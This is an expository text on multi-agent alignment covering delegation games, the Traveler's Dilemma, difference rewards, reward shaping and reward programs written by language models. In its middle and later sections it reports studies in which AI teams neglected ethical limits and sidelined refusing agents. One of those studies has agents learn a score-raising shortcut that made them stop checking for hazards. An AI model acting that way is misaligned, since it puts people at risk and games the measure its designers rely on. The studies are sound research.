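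Suppose the designers give each car its passenger's payoffs. If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 4 from B and only 2 from A. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 3 either way. B is never worse for car 1 and sometimes better, and by the same reasoning A is never worse for car 2. The cars play (B, A) and the passengers get 4 and 6. (A, B) is also an equilibrium, since neither car gains by switching alone, but the cars would play it only if each were certain of the other's choice. If there is any chance that car 2 will take A, car 1 prefers B.

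Correcting car 1 alone would have been enough, because car 2 already takes the autobahn under its original utility. Correcting only car 2 would achieve little, because car 1 would still take the autobahn and passenger 2 would get 3 on either route.

### Four measures of control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish control, which concerns a principal and its agent, from cooperation, which concerns the agents as a group. Either can fail because of the agents' objectives or their capabilities. Car 1 may take the wrong road because its utility leaves out the view or because it is bad at planning routes. The cars may cause a jam because both prefer the same empty road or because they can't communicate well enough to avoid each other. The model therefore uses four measures between 0 and 1 for individual alignment, individual capability, collective alignment and collective capability.

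The two alignment measures compare payoff functions. Since rescaling a function does not change the preferences it expresses, the first step is to normalise each function u by subtracting a central value c and dividing by m, the size of what remains. After normalisation, two functions are identical exactly when they express the same preferences.

In a worked version of the car example, c is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoff, and the size ‖x‖ of a list of numbers x is its largest absolute value. The cars' utilities run from 0 to 6, so c and m are both 3. Passenger 1's payoffs run from 2 to 4, so c is 3 and m is 1. If p and a are the normalised payoffs of a principal and its agent, their individual alignment is

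IA = 1 − ½ · ‖p − a‖

| | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Passenger 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Size of difference | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |

The largest difference is 4/3, so car 1's individual alignment is 1/3. Car 2 differs from its passenger only at (A, B), by 1/3, so its individual alignment is 5/6. This fits the earlier finding that car 1's utility is the one to correct.

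Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the group:

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ/M) · ‖w − aᵢ‖

Here M is the sum of all the mᵢ, and w = Σᵢ (uᵢ − cᵢ)/M is the group's combined utility. Agents with stronger preferences, and thus a larger m, count for more. For the cars, w is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1 in the four outcomes. Each car differs from w by at most 2/3, so their collective alignment is 1/3. The same calculation for the passengers gives 5/8, so the passengers are more closely aligned with each other than the cars that represent them are.

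Measuring size by the largest value keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can give an alignment of 0 to preferences that are not exact opposites. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the mean and use Euclidean length, which avoids this problem.

Capability concerns how the agents play. Individual capability is the share of the attainable range that an agent captures, given what the others do. When car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 can get anything from 2 to 3. A car that tosses a coin gets 2.5 on average, so its capability in that situation is 0.5.

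Welfare is the agents' average payoff. Collective capability is the fraction of the gap between welfare in their worst equilibrium and the highest welfare they could reach that the agents can be relied on to close. The cars average 3 in their only equilibrium and could average 4 if one of them took the beachfront. If they can guarantee an average of 3.5, through messages, norms or any other means, their collective capability is 0.5. But better cooperation between the cars does not always help the passengers much. The cars average 4 whichever of them takes the beachfront, while the passengers average 5 if it is car 1 and only 3 if it is car 2.

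### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem limits the principals' loss, which is the gap between the highest welfare they could have had and the welfare they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r · [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

There are n pairs of principal and agent, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal i's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how size is measured. The first term is the loss from agents having the wrong utilities. The second term covers the agents' mistakes and their failures to cooperate. In it, CC is collective capability, w* is the highest welfare the agents could reach, w₀ is their welfare in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ is the lowest welfare compatible with their individual capabilities. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals' and lies between the smallest and largest of the ratios m̂ᵢ/mᵢ.

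The remainder R can arise when those ratios differ. Suppose that one plan gives two passengers 2 and 6, and another gives them 3 and 1. Each car has exactly its passenger's preferences, but car 1's utilities are ten times as large as its passenger's payoffs. If the cars cooperate perfectly to maximise their own total, they choose the second plan, which raises their total from 26 to 31 but cuts the passengers' total from 8 to 4. Perfect alignment and perfect capability therefore guarantee only that the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals. To guarantee the highest welfare as well, the agents' utilities must have the same relative strengths as their principals' payoffs. With a suitable r, the remainder disappears if all the ratios are equal, or if all the agents have the same preferences.

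A separate bound uses collective alignment (CA) to limit the gap between ideal welfare, which is the welfare if everyone could get their favourite outcome at once, and the highest possible welfare. This gap is at most (K · M/n)(1 − CA). For the cars, K is 1 and the bound is 2, which equals the actual gap between their ideal welfare of 6 and their highest possible welfare of 4.

The main theorem gives a much looser bound in this example. The first term is 7/3 and the others add up to 4/3, for a total of about 3.7. The passengers lose 2.5, and the largest loss possible in the game is 3.5. A designer who knew only the measures would therefore learn nothing from the bound, even in a game with four outcomes, so it is more useful as a list of what has to go right.

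Individual mistakes are on that list because even small ones can have large effects when agents interact. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and each gets 100 if both choose A. Otherwise, an agent that chooses A gets 1, each agent gets 0.99 if both choose B, and every other choice gets 0. A is always the best choice, so rational agents get 100 each. If both choose B, each gets only 0.99, even though that is 99% of the most it could have got given the other's choice. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any error rate, however small, some game allows a collapse of this kind, but they note that many games are far more robust.

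To see how the measures behave in typical cases, the researchers generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes. They held three measures at 0.9, varied the fourth, and recorded the principals' average welfare over 25 games at each step. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes and with other values of the fixed measures, but the bounds became looser.

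These calculations require both complete payoff tables. In practice a designer would have a sample of outcomes at best, so Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate the measures from samples, using 100 random games of each size, from 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Each observation gave the agents' utilities and the principals' payoffs for one outcome. Alignment was relatively easy to estimate because it only requires comparing the two sets of payoffs over the sampled outcomes. A designer can therefore check an agent's alignment without writing down the payoff of every outcome, provided that the sample includes the outcomes that matter. For example, a robot that likes lava can look perfectly aligned if no sampled route crosses lava.

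Capability is much harder to estimate. An observer would need to compare the agents' results with bad outcomes, but capable agents avoid those outcomes. The observer also has to see the agents act both alone and together. Even then, the proposed method gives only upper limits. If no utility is negative, the limit on collective capability is the lowest observed welfare divided by the highest. If the cars average 3 on some days and 4 on others, the limit is 3/4, but their collective capability is 0 because they guarantee nothing beyond their equilibrium.

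### Why nearly correct payoffs are not enough

Giving each car its passenger's payoffs solved the problem because the passengers favoured the same outcome. It does not help if the principals themselves face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each principal gets 99 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 100 and the other gets 0. Agents that represent their principals perfectly and make no mistakes will both defect. The principals then lose 98% of the range between their ideal and worst welfare, and Sourbut and colleagues show that other payoffs can bring this loss arbitrarily close to 100%. Both principals would do better with agents that did not simply maximise their principals' payoffs, which is one reason to deliberately give an agent a different utility from its principal's.

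A conflict between the principals could explain this loss, since the game's collective alignment, measured by the largest difference, is 0. The Traveler's Dilemma is more troubling because its players want almost the same thing.

In the original story, which *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?* (2024) retells, an airline breaks identical antiques belonging to two travellers. Each names a value between 2 and 100. If the claims match, the airline pays that amount to both. Otherwise, the lower claimant gets the lower claim plus 2 and the higher claimant gets the lower claim minus 2. The service-quality game of Conitzer and Oesterheld, introduced earlier, is a version of this with levels from 0 to 7 and a bonus of 4 for the lower choice, or 2 each for a tie. Its top corner looks like this from one agent's side:

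| Own quality | Other chooses 7 | Other chooses 6 | Other chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The incentive to undercut makes quality 0 the only equilibrium, and rational agents can reach it by reasoning alone. Quality 7 is never a best reply, so a rational agent will not choose it. An agent that expects the other to be rational has no reason to choose 6 either, since 6 is a best reply only to 7. Repeating this argument eliminates every level except 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that agents using common learning methods that consider only their own utility, such as gradient ascent, would also end up at 0.

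The measures from the delegation game show how little the agents disagree. If N is the highest quality level and we measure size by the largest value, as before, collective alignment is 1 − 4/(N + 3), and the agents lose N/(N + 3) of their welfare range in equilibrium.

| Highest quality | Collective alignment | Share of welfare range lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
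| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Sourbut and colleagues consider a Traveler's Dilemma in which every agent is fully rational and perfectly aligned with its own principal. They prove that as the number of levels grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical and the agents lose almost everything.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give two readings of the game. In the first, two groups of people have slightly different objectives, and each group has an agent that represents it perfectly. In the second, everyone cares only about quality, and both agents have slightly wrong utilities. Each agent's individual alignment with the public is then the same as the collective alignment in the table, but the public gets the worst service possible. A designer who tested either agent alone would find almost nothing wrong with it.

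How accurately the designer has to specify the payoffs depends on how finely the agents can undercut each other. An agent that drops one level from a tie loses 1 in quality and gains half the bonus. With a bonus of 4, it gains 1 overall. With a bonus of 1, it would lose 0.5, so two agents at quality 7 would stay there. But if the agents could adjust quality in steps of a tenth, they would undercut each other down to 0 even with a bonus of 1.

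People tend to claim more than the equilibrium amount, and so do some language models. In *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), copies of small open models played the game for 200 rounds. Models trained further after pretraining made claims that averaged about 60% to 67% of the way up the range. But these models expected the game to continue, and repetition can make high claims rational.

One-shot play is a closer test of the argument. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played a Traveler's Dilemma with claims from $2 to $5 and three other social dilemmas. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The newer models defected almost every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Agents that are better at pursuing their assigned utility can therefore do worse as a group.

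Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways of changing the game without changing the players' utilities. One is a mediator to which players can delegate their decision. Suppose players know it will claim $5 for each of them if both delegate, and $2 for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets $5. A player who backs out while the other delegates gets at most $2, so neither has a reason to back out. Designing this mediator requires knowing only that each player prefers both delegating to backing out alone, not the exact payoffs. A navigation service that routes all participating cars centrally works in a similar way.

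Averaged over the four dilemmas, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation with neither mediators nor contracts, 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts for payments between players. In the delegation game's terms, mediators and contracts raise collective capability. Mutual defection is still a possible equilibrium with either one, and the models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves, so success depended on finding a good one.

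### Would one shared objective prevent this?

One objection is that these games arise only because the agents have different utilities. If every agent served one shared objective, no agent could gain at another's expense. The mathematics of delegation games supports this, since some outcome is best for every agent at once when collective alignment is 1. In the quality game, an agent that cared only about overall quality would have nothing to gain by undercutting, and choosing 7 would never be worse than choosing a lower level.

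But the principals would first have to agree on the objective. For the two cars, an obvious choice is the sum of the passengers' payoffs, which requires measuring both payoffs on a common scale. These passengers agree on the best outcome, but if each wanted the autobahn to themselves, someone would have to decide whose journey counted for more. The objective would also have to govern every agent whose actions matter, including those built by competitors, and any private bonus would have to be too small to make undercutting worthwhile. Somebody would then have to turn the objective into a reward that reflects what each agent contributed.

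Even if the designers managed all of this, the agents would still have to coordinate. With the sum as their shared utility, the cars get 5 from (A, A), 6 from (A, B), 10 from (B, A) and 3 from (B, B). Suppose they expect to play (A, B). The total drops to 3 if only car 1 switches and to 5 if only car 2 switches, so they must both switch to get 10. When each car had only its own passenger's payoffs, a slight doubt about the other car was enough to move them away from this equilibrium. Under the shared objective, they need a message or a convention. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call failures among agents with the same goal miscoordination, and distinguish them from conflict among agents with different goals.

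Agents can also influence one another's views. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes simulated populations of agents that each gave the aligned answer when questioned alone. When enough agents arguing for the opposite position joined the group, the others adopted that position and kept it after the newcomers left. A shared objective would have to be correct at the start and also withstand such pressure.

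Teams of language models provide a partial test of the shared-objective view. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with cooperative teams built from the same model on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In the consulting tasks, some agents refused to take part in a harmful proposal, and the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. But refusals explained only about 22% of the ethical gap in the main comparison. Agents working on narrow parts of a task also lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole.

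*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines the cause more closely. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient, and no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about 1 point. More capable models did not consistently have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on another task.

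Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the finished system for harm, and they often left alone problems they saw outside their own part. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and to give one programmer responsibility for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code.

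These experiments show that telling every agent the same goal is not enough to make a team pursue it as a single agent would. They do not refute the claim that agents with identical utilities would avoid the Traveler's Dilemma, because each agent also had its own instructions, and nobody knows what utility, if any, each was pursuing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also points out that studies of this kind have not established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

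## Dividing a team's objective into a reward for each agent

Suppose a team of agents has a single objective, so the agents, unlike the two cars, don't serve separate principals. This objective, usually written G, assigns a number to the agents' joint behavior. Each agent still learns from its own reward, so the designer has to find individual rewards that lead the team to a high G.

The designer could give every agent the team's objective, G, as its reward, or reward each agent for what it achieves on its own. Both choices often fail, for reasons that Wolpert and Tumer (1999) explain in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a founding text of what is now called the theory of collectives.

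### Two requirements

Private rewards should be aligned with G, meaning that if an agent raises its own reward by changing its action while the others act as before, G also rises. When this holds for every agent, no agent can raise G at a Nash equilibrium of the private rewards by changing only its own action.

Rewards should also be learnable, meaning that an agent can see the effect of its own actions in its reward. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, measure this by how much a reward changes with the agent's own actions compared with those of the other agents.

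Rewarding every agent with the team's objective, G, aligns them perfectly, but in a large team each agent's effect on G is hard to distinguish from the effects of the others. Tumer and Agogino compare this to stock options, which work better in small companies because an employee of a large one can hardly see how their work affects the share price. A reward based on an agent's own results is easier to learn from, but agents may compete for the same results.

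### The difference reward

The difference reward compares the team's result with the result it would have had without the agent:

D_i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while the others keep to their actions z. The second term does not depend on what i does, so it cancels:

D_i(b, z) − D_i(a, z) = G(b, z) − G(a, z)

Any change that i makes alone therefore alters its reward and G by the same amount, which guarantees alignment. The subtraction also improves learnability, because whatever the other agents achieve independently of i appears in both terms and cancels. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as if he had never existed.

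For example, three agents each choose between a site worth 10 and a site worth 6. G is the total value of the sites that at least one agent visits, so each site counts only once.

| Sites chosen | G | Value of visited site | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10, 10, 6 | 16 | 10, 10, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| 10, 6, 6 | 16 | 10, 6, 6 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 |

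If each agent receives the value of the site it visits, all three go to the site worth 10 and stay there, because the other site is worth only 6. With the difference reward, each agent gets 0 there, because the team would have collected the 10 without it. An agent that moves to the other site gets 6. Once both sites have a visitor, no agent gains by moving, and G is at its maximum of 16.

If all three agents received G, they would also have a reason to spread out, but might struggle to learn this in a larger system. Suppose there are 100 such groups, each with its own two sites, and every agent is still choosing at random. The total from the other 99 groups varies with a standard deviation of about 36, while one agent's choice changes G by at most 10. In the difference reward, the contributions of those 99 groups cancel out.

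Difference rewards need not add up to G. In the second row of the table they add up to 6, although the team collected 16. They can also add up to more than G. If two robots earn 10 by carrying a load that neither can lift alone, each has a difference reward of 10, which makes 20 in total. This is not a problem when training software, because the rewards are only numbers, but a company with a fixed revenue could not pay its staff this way.

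Fixed shares of the team's result do add up to the whole, but they give each agent too little reason to help when most of the benefit goes to others. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this in a game for two language-model agents. An agent could give up a local reward of 0.35 and lose a further amount, for instance 0.10, to discover a hazard for its partner, which secured a team result worth 1. The team's net gain is then 0.55, but an agent that maximises its own payoff should help only if its share of the result is at least 0.45. Across nine values of that further loss, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to help differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average. Two other models also stayed close to the prediction, and two more helped most of the time even when it lowered their own payoff. A difference reward would give the agent the full 0.55.

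But alignment does not guarantee the best outcome. Like the two cars when they shared one objective, a team can get stuck in an inferior equilibrium that it can leave only if two agents switch at once. A difference reward does not remove such equilibria, because it rises only when one agent's change raises G.

The designer can subtract something other than the result without the agent, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. One alternative is the average of G over the agent's possible actions. If the other two agents are at the 10, then G is 10 if the agent joins them and 16 if it goes to the 6. The average is 13, so the agent gets −3 for joining them and 3 for going to the 6. In theory this version is easier to learn from. But the average should reflect how often the agent takes each action, so the reward changes as the agent learns.

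### Rovers collecting tokens

Tumer and Agogino tested these rewards in a simplified model of rovers collecting rocks on Mars. Agents moved around a grid and picked up tokens worth between 0 and 1. G was the total value collected in an episode, with each token counted only once. The smaller setting had 40 agents taking 20 steps on a 20 × 20 grid, and the larger had 100 agents taking 32 steps on a 32 × 32 grid. The agents learned across 1,000 episodes.

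The researchers compared five rewards: the tokens an agent collected itself, G, the difference reward, the version that subtracts an average of G, and a difference reward that replaces the agent's action with an average action instead of removing the agent. The most valuable tokens were in one corner. Agents rewarded for their own tokens all headed there, and so did worse than agents moving at random. Agents rewarded with G did slightly better but learned slowly. The difference reward and the version that subtracts an average of G worked very well, and replacing the agent's action with an average action came close to the optimum.

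When Tumer and Agogino increased the number of agents from 10 to 100 while keeping the task equally difficult, the performance of agents that received G fell rapidly, while agents that received the other aligned rewards were barely affected. A different distribution of tokens changed how badly the selfish agents did, but agents that received difference rewards still did better.

A smaller example shows how the difference reward works over time. Two agents take two steps each in a world of six squares, with one token worth 10 and another worth 5. Agent 2 can take the 10 on its first step, but agent 1 would otherwise reach it one step later. If agent 2 takes the 10, its difference reward is 10 on the first step and −10 on the second, when agent 1 would have collected the token, for a total of 0. If agent 2 takes the 5 instead, its total is 5 and the team collects 15 rather than 10. Agents rewarded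 for their own tokens settle on a team total of 10, because agent 2 earns more by taking the 10 than the 5.

### Hints that leave the equilibria unchanged

Agents also learn slowly when the reward comes long after the actions that earned it. A cook that is rewarded only for delivering soup may never discover that it needs to put onions in the pot. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. These rewards can backfire. If the cook earns a point each time it picks up a dish, it may keep picking it up and putting it down instead of making soup.

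Potential-based shaping prevents this by assigning each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough guess of how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 1 when the cook holds a dish and 0 otherwise. Picking up the dish earns 0.9. Putting it down on the next step costs 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the cook gains nothing from the loop. Over a whole episode that ends in a state with potential 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This sum is the same whatever the agent does.

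Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping does not change the Nash equilibria of a game with several learners. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same by another method. They also proved a converse, that if the extra reward for moving between states is not potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria it changes. For deterministic environments, *ARMS* (2026) gives a different condition that also preserves equilibria, which is that each agent's new reward function keeps the ordering of the old one.

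Shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria, but Devlin and Kudenko found that it can change which one the agents reach, because it affects what they try while learning. The team can end up at a better or worse equilibrium depending on how good the designer's guess at Φ is. Shaping also preserves bad equilibria. If the three agents in the earlier example each receive the value of the site they visit, potential-based hints cannot stop them from all choosing the site worth 10, so the designer has to align the rewards before adding shaping.

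The guarantee holds for any potential, so designers can use a potential to add information they don't fully trust. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses multimodal comparisons to estimate how much each agent contributed, and adds the resulting scores as a potential. Errors in the scores may slow learning, but they don't change the equilibria.

### Rewards found by trial

These guarantees all concern the best actions for a given reward, but an agent with limited computing time may not find those actions. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams* (2012), Liu, Singh and colleagues looked for rewards that make up for such limits. They built on work by Bratman and colleagues, who had shown that a single agent with little time to plan can score higher on its true objective if it spends some of that time learning a different reward.

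In the team version, two agents that could not communicate planned by simulating 2 to 8 steps ahead, with 50 to 500 simulations per decision. Each agent's reward was the team reward plus a bonus, θ(1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since it was last in the same place. Each agent adjusted its own θ to raise the team reward. A positive θ encourages exploration because the bonus for returning to a place grows with time away, from 0.5θ after 2 steps to 0.9θ after 10.

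The researchers compared three kinds of team on two tasks. One kind planned with the team reward alone, in another each agent learned its own θ, and in the third both agents learned a common θ. In the first task, Food-Shelter, the team earned 1 for each piece of food and lost 1 whenever its shelter was broken. An intact shelter broke with probability 0.3 at each step and stayed broken until an agent repaired it, and food kept appearing in new places. In the second, Pursuit, the team earned 1 each time the agents trapped a prey in a corner.

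At every level of computing time, both kinds of learned reward beat the team reward, even though learning them took some of that time. In Food-Shelter, separate rewards did slightly better than a common one. One agent usually learned a θ near zero and stayed by the shelter, while the other learned a positive θ and searched for food. In Pursuit, where the agents have similar roles, the common reward did better. In Food-Shelter, agents that could plan far enough ahead specialised just as well with the team reward alone, so the learned rewards mainly compensated for short-sighted planning.

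In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), agents start with their own objectives and learn to mix them. Each agent is trained on a weighted sum of all the agents' losses (a loss is a reward with the sign reversed), and the weights adapt to improve a global objective that the designer chooses.

One test used a road network with four drivers that demonstrates Braess's paradox. Each of two routes has one road that takes 10 minutes per car on it and another that always takes 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, every trip takes 65 minutes. Adding an instant shortcut between the two congestible roads gives every driver a reason to use it, and every trip then takes 80 minutes.

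A difference reward based on total travel time would act like a toll here. A driver on the crowded shortcut spends 80 minutes and adds a total of 60 minutes to the other three drivers' trips. Moving to one of the original routes raises the driver's own time to 85 minutes but reduces the time added to the others' trips to 30. The sum falls from 140 to 115 minutes, and if drivers keep switching one at a time for this reason, they all end up at 65 minutes again.

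Kwon and colleagues trained the drivers on four global objectives: total commuting time, inequality between commuting times, the sum of the two, and a measure of carbon emissions. Over 10 training runs, drivers usually did best on a measure when trained on it. Commuting time was the exception, since drivers trained on time plus inequality had shorter commutes than those trained on time alone. The researchers think the inequality term helped learning converge on the best solution.

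The second test was Clean Up, a game in which seven agents earn rewards by eating apples. The apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. When every agent received the sum of all rewards, two or three agents cleaned constantly while the others ate. Agents that learned to mix their rewards to promote both total reward and equality earned about as much in total, and their individual rewards were far more equal.

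The researchers then tested these agents alongside unfamiliar ones, including free riders, agents that took turns, and agents that cleaned only if others did. The agents trained for total reward plus equality earned the highest average reward. They did better than agents trained directly in the test scenarios, though that training may not have found the best behaviour. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the equality term taught the agents to take turns, which would make them less dependent on particular partners.

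The Clean Up results come from only three training runs, but they show that a reward perfectly aligned with G is not always the best one for training. Mixing rewards also has limits. For a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent chooses a number between 0 and 1, Kwon and colleagues prove that some pairs of choices are unreachable if the weights may only redistribute losses, but that every pair is reachable if the weights may also discard some of the losses. Redistribution also changes nothing if all the agents already have the same objective.

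### Reward programs written by language models

Writing helpful rewards by hand takes expertise and many attempts. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (March 2026), Urgun and Gungor instead had a language model write short programs that calculated an extra reward for each agent at every time step. The task was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks earn a shared 20 points for each soup they deliver and nothing for the work in between.

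In each of two rounds, the language model wrote four programs. The researchers checked that each program ran properly and kept its rewards within bounds, then used it to train new cooks from scratch. The language model received feedback on the scores, on how evenly the extra rewards were spread, and on how closely the cooks' actions depended on each other. Only the points for delivered soups determined which program won. The soups delivered per episode in four kitchens were:

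| Kitchen | Points for soups only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The largest gain was in Coordination Ring, where cooks can block each other in a circular corridor. In Forced Coordination, where cooks have to pass ingredients over a counter, the language model also learned to spread the extra rewards more evenly between them. But the only baseline was a reward without hints, and adding almost any sensible hint might improve on that.

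A follow-up by Urgun (2026), in *GARDEN*, used a stronger baseline, the hints that the environments' developers had built in. GPT-6.1 Sol, which could read the source code, analyse recordings and run trial training sessions, wrote one program for Overcooked and another for SMAX, a combat game. Urgun then froze each program and used it to train new agents in scenarios that the language model had not seen, with 10 training runs for each.

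In two new kitchens, the cooks scored 58.2% and 52.5% more than with the built-in hints. In SMAX, a team of ten marines won 96.1% of battles against eleven opponents, up from 27.3%, and teams with randomly chosen units won 83.6%, up from 74.6%. The average win rate across both settings was 89.9%, compared with 84.2% and 79.2% for two methods that gave the language model less information. However, GARDEN made 155 calls to the language model, while the other two methods made 18 each. Urgun also ran each search only once.

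An early SMAX program penalised each unit for failing to survive, and its team won 22 of 256 battles. The language model then removed these individual penalties, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and adjusted several other terms. The new team won 238 of 256. Removing the individual penalties may have helped, but we can't tell how much because the revision changed several things at once.

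These programs don't have to use the potential-based form, so they may change a game's equilibria. Urgun and Gungor judged every program by the original task score, which is a safeguard only to the extent that the score reflects what the designer wants.

### The need to compute G

None of the methods in this section reveals the raw payoff behind the team's objective, G. If G omits the harm of driving into lava, each agent's difference reward omits it too, and a well-coordinated team may drive into lava more efficiently than a poorly coordinated one.

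Difference rewards require G both for what happened and for situations that did not happen. This is easy with tokens, since a program can delete one rover's path and add up what the others visited. The program leaves the other paths unchanged, although those rovers might have gone elsewhere without the deleted one. Tumer and Agogino point out that G may even have to cover impossible situations, such as an agent taking a third of each of three actions. Devlin and Kudenko note that methods of this kind require knowing the reward function or all the agents' actions, information that is often unavailable in practice.

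Searching for each agent's reward by trial avoids calculating how the team would do without that agent, but it requires evaluating the team's objective, G, over many complete training runs. Each trial in GARDEN took about 5 million steps. That is feasible in a simulator, but not if people have to judge every result or if a failed trial would cause real harm.

The problem is even harder for teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that credit may belong to a role, a message or a coordinator's decision to create another agent. It isn't obvious what the team would have done without any one of these. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), found 56 main methods for assigning credit when training language models, only 4 of which were for several agents.

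Malenfant's study shows why such counterfactuals can be worth computing. In the full game, each agent has to avoid an unsafe option that only its partner can identify, and identifying it has a cost. Malenfant first used an optimiser that rewrote the agents' instructions to raise their score. Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped checking for hazards. They had learned that the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to 0% when he reversed it.

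Malenfant then gave credit for a check only if it improved the result. He replayed each case with and without the check, in four versions that looked identical to the agents but had different unsafe options, and the check had to beat the best alternative in all four. He could run these replays because he had written the game and knew every hidden fact in it. With instructions optimised this way, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept checking and succeeded whether the pattern was present, absent or reversed. Three smaller models also kept checking but often failed to use what they learned.

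## Giving learning agents social preferences over raw payoffs

Agents that serve different principals have no common objective G from which a designer could derive their rewards. The designer can instead give each agent an other-regarding preference, a utility that depends on other agents' payoffs as well as its own. The idea comes from social psychology, where it explains why people often cooperate in games that would lead selfish players to defect.

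### From the given matrix to the effective matrix

The simplest way to get from the given matrix, set by the rules, to the effective matrix on which a player acts is to add a multiple of the other player's raw payoff:

u₁ = r₁ + λ · r₂

A positive λ makes player 1 altruistic and a negative λ makes it spiteful. Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, trace weighted sums of this kind back to the 1880s. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section have a λ of 1/2, the effective matrix is:

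| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A now does better by cooperating whatever B does. In the given matrix, cooperating always lowers A's own payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3, so cooperation becomes dominant once λ exceeds 1/3.

How much cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's can depend on what the other player does. Suppose the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is 5 instead of 4. Cooperating with a cooperator then lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, which is worthwhile if λ is above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers it by 1 and raises the other's by 4, which is worthwhile if λ is above 1/4. For any λ between these values, each player wants to cooperate if the other defects and defect if the other cooperates, which makes the game Chicken. A designer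 who wrote 4 when the true payoff was 5, and chose a λ of 1/2, would have built agents that compete over who gets to defect.

In a game that lasts thousands of steps, nobody can calculate the threshold from a payoff matrix. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training agents that keep a share s of their own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With two agents, this is equivalent to setting λ = (1 − s)/s, so the threshold of 1/3 corresponds to keeping three quarters of one's own reward. The researchers trained seven selfish agents, then lowered s in steps until the group's total reward was statistically as good as the best they measured.

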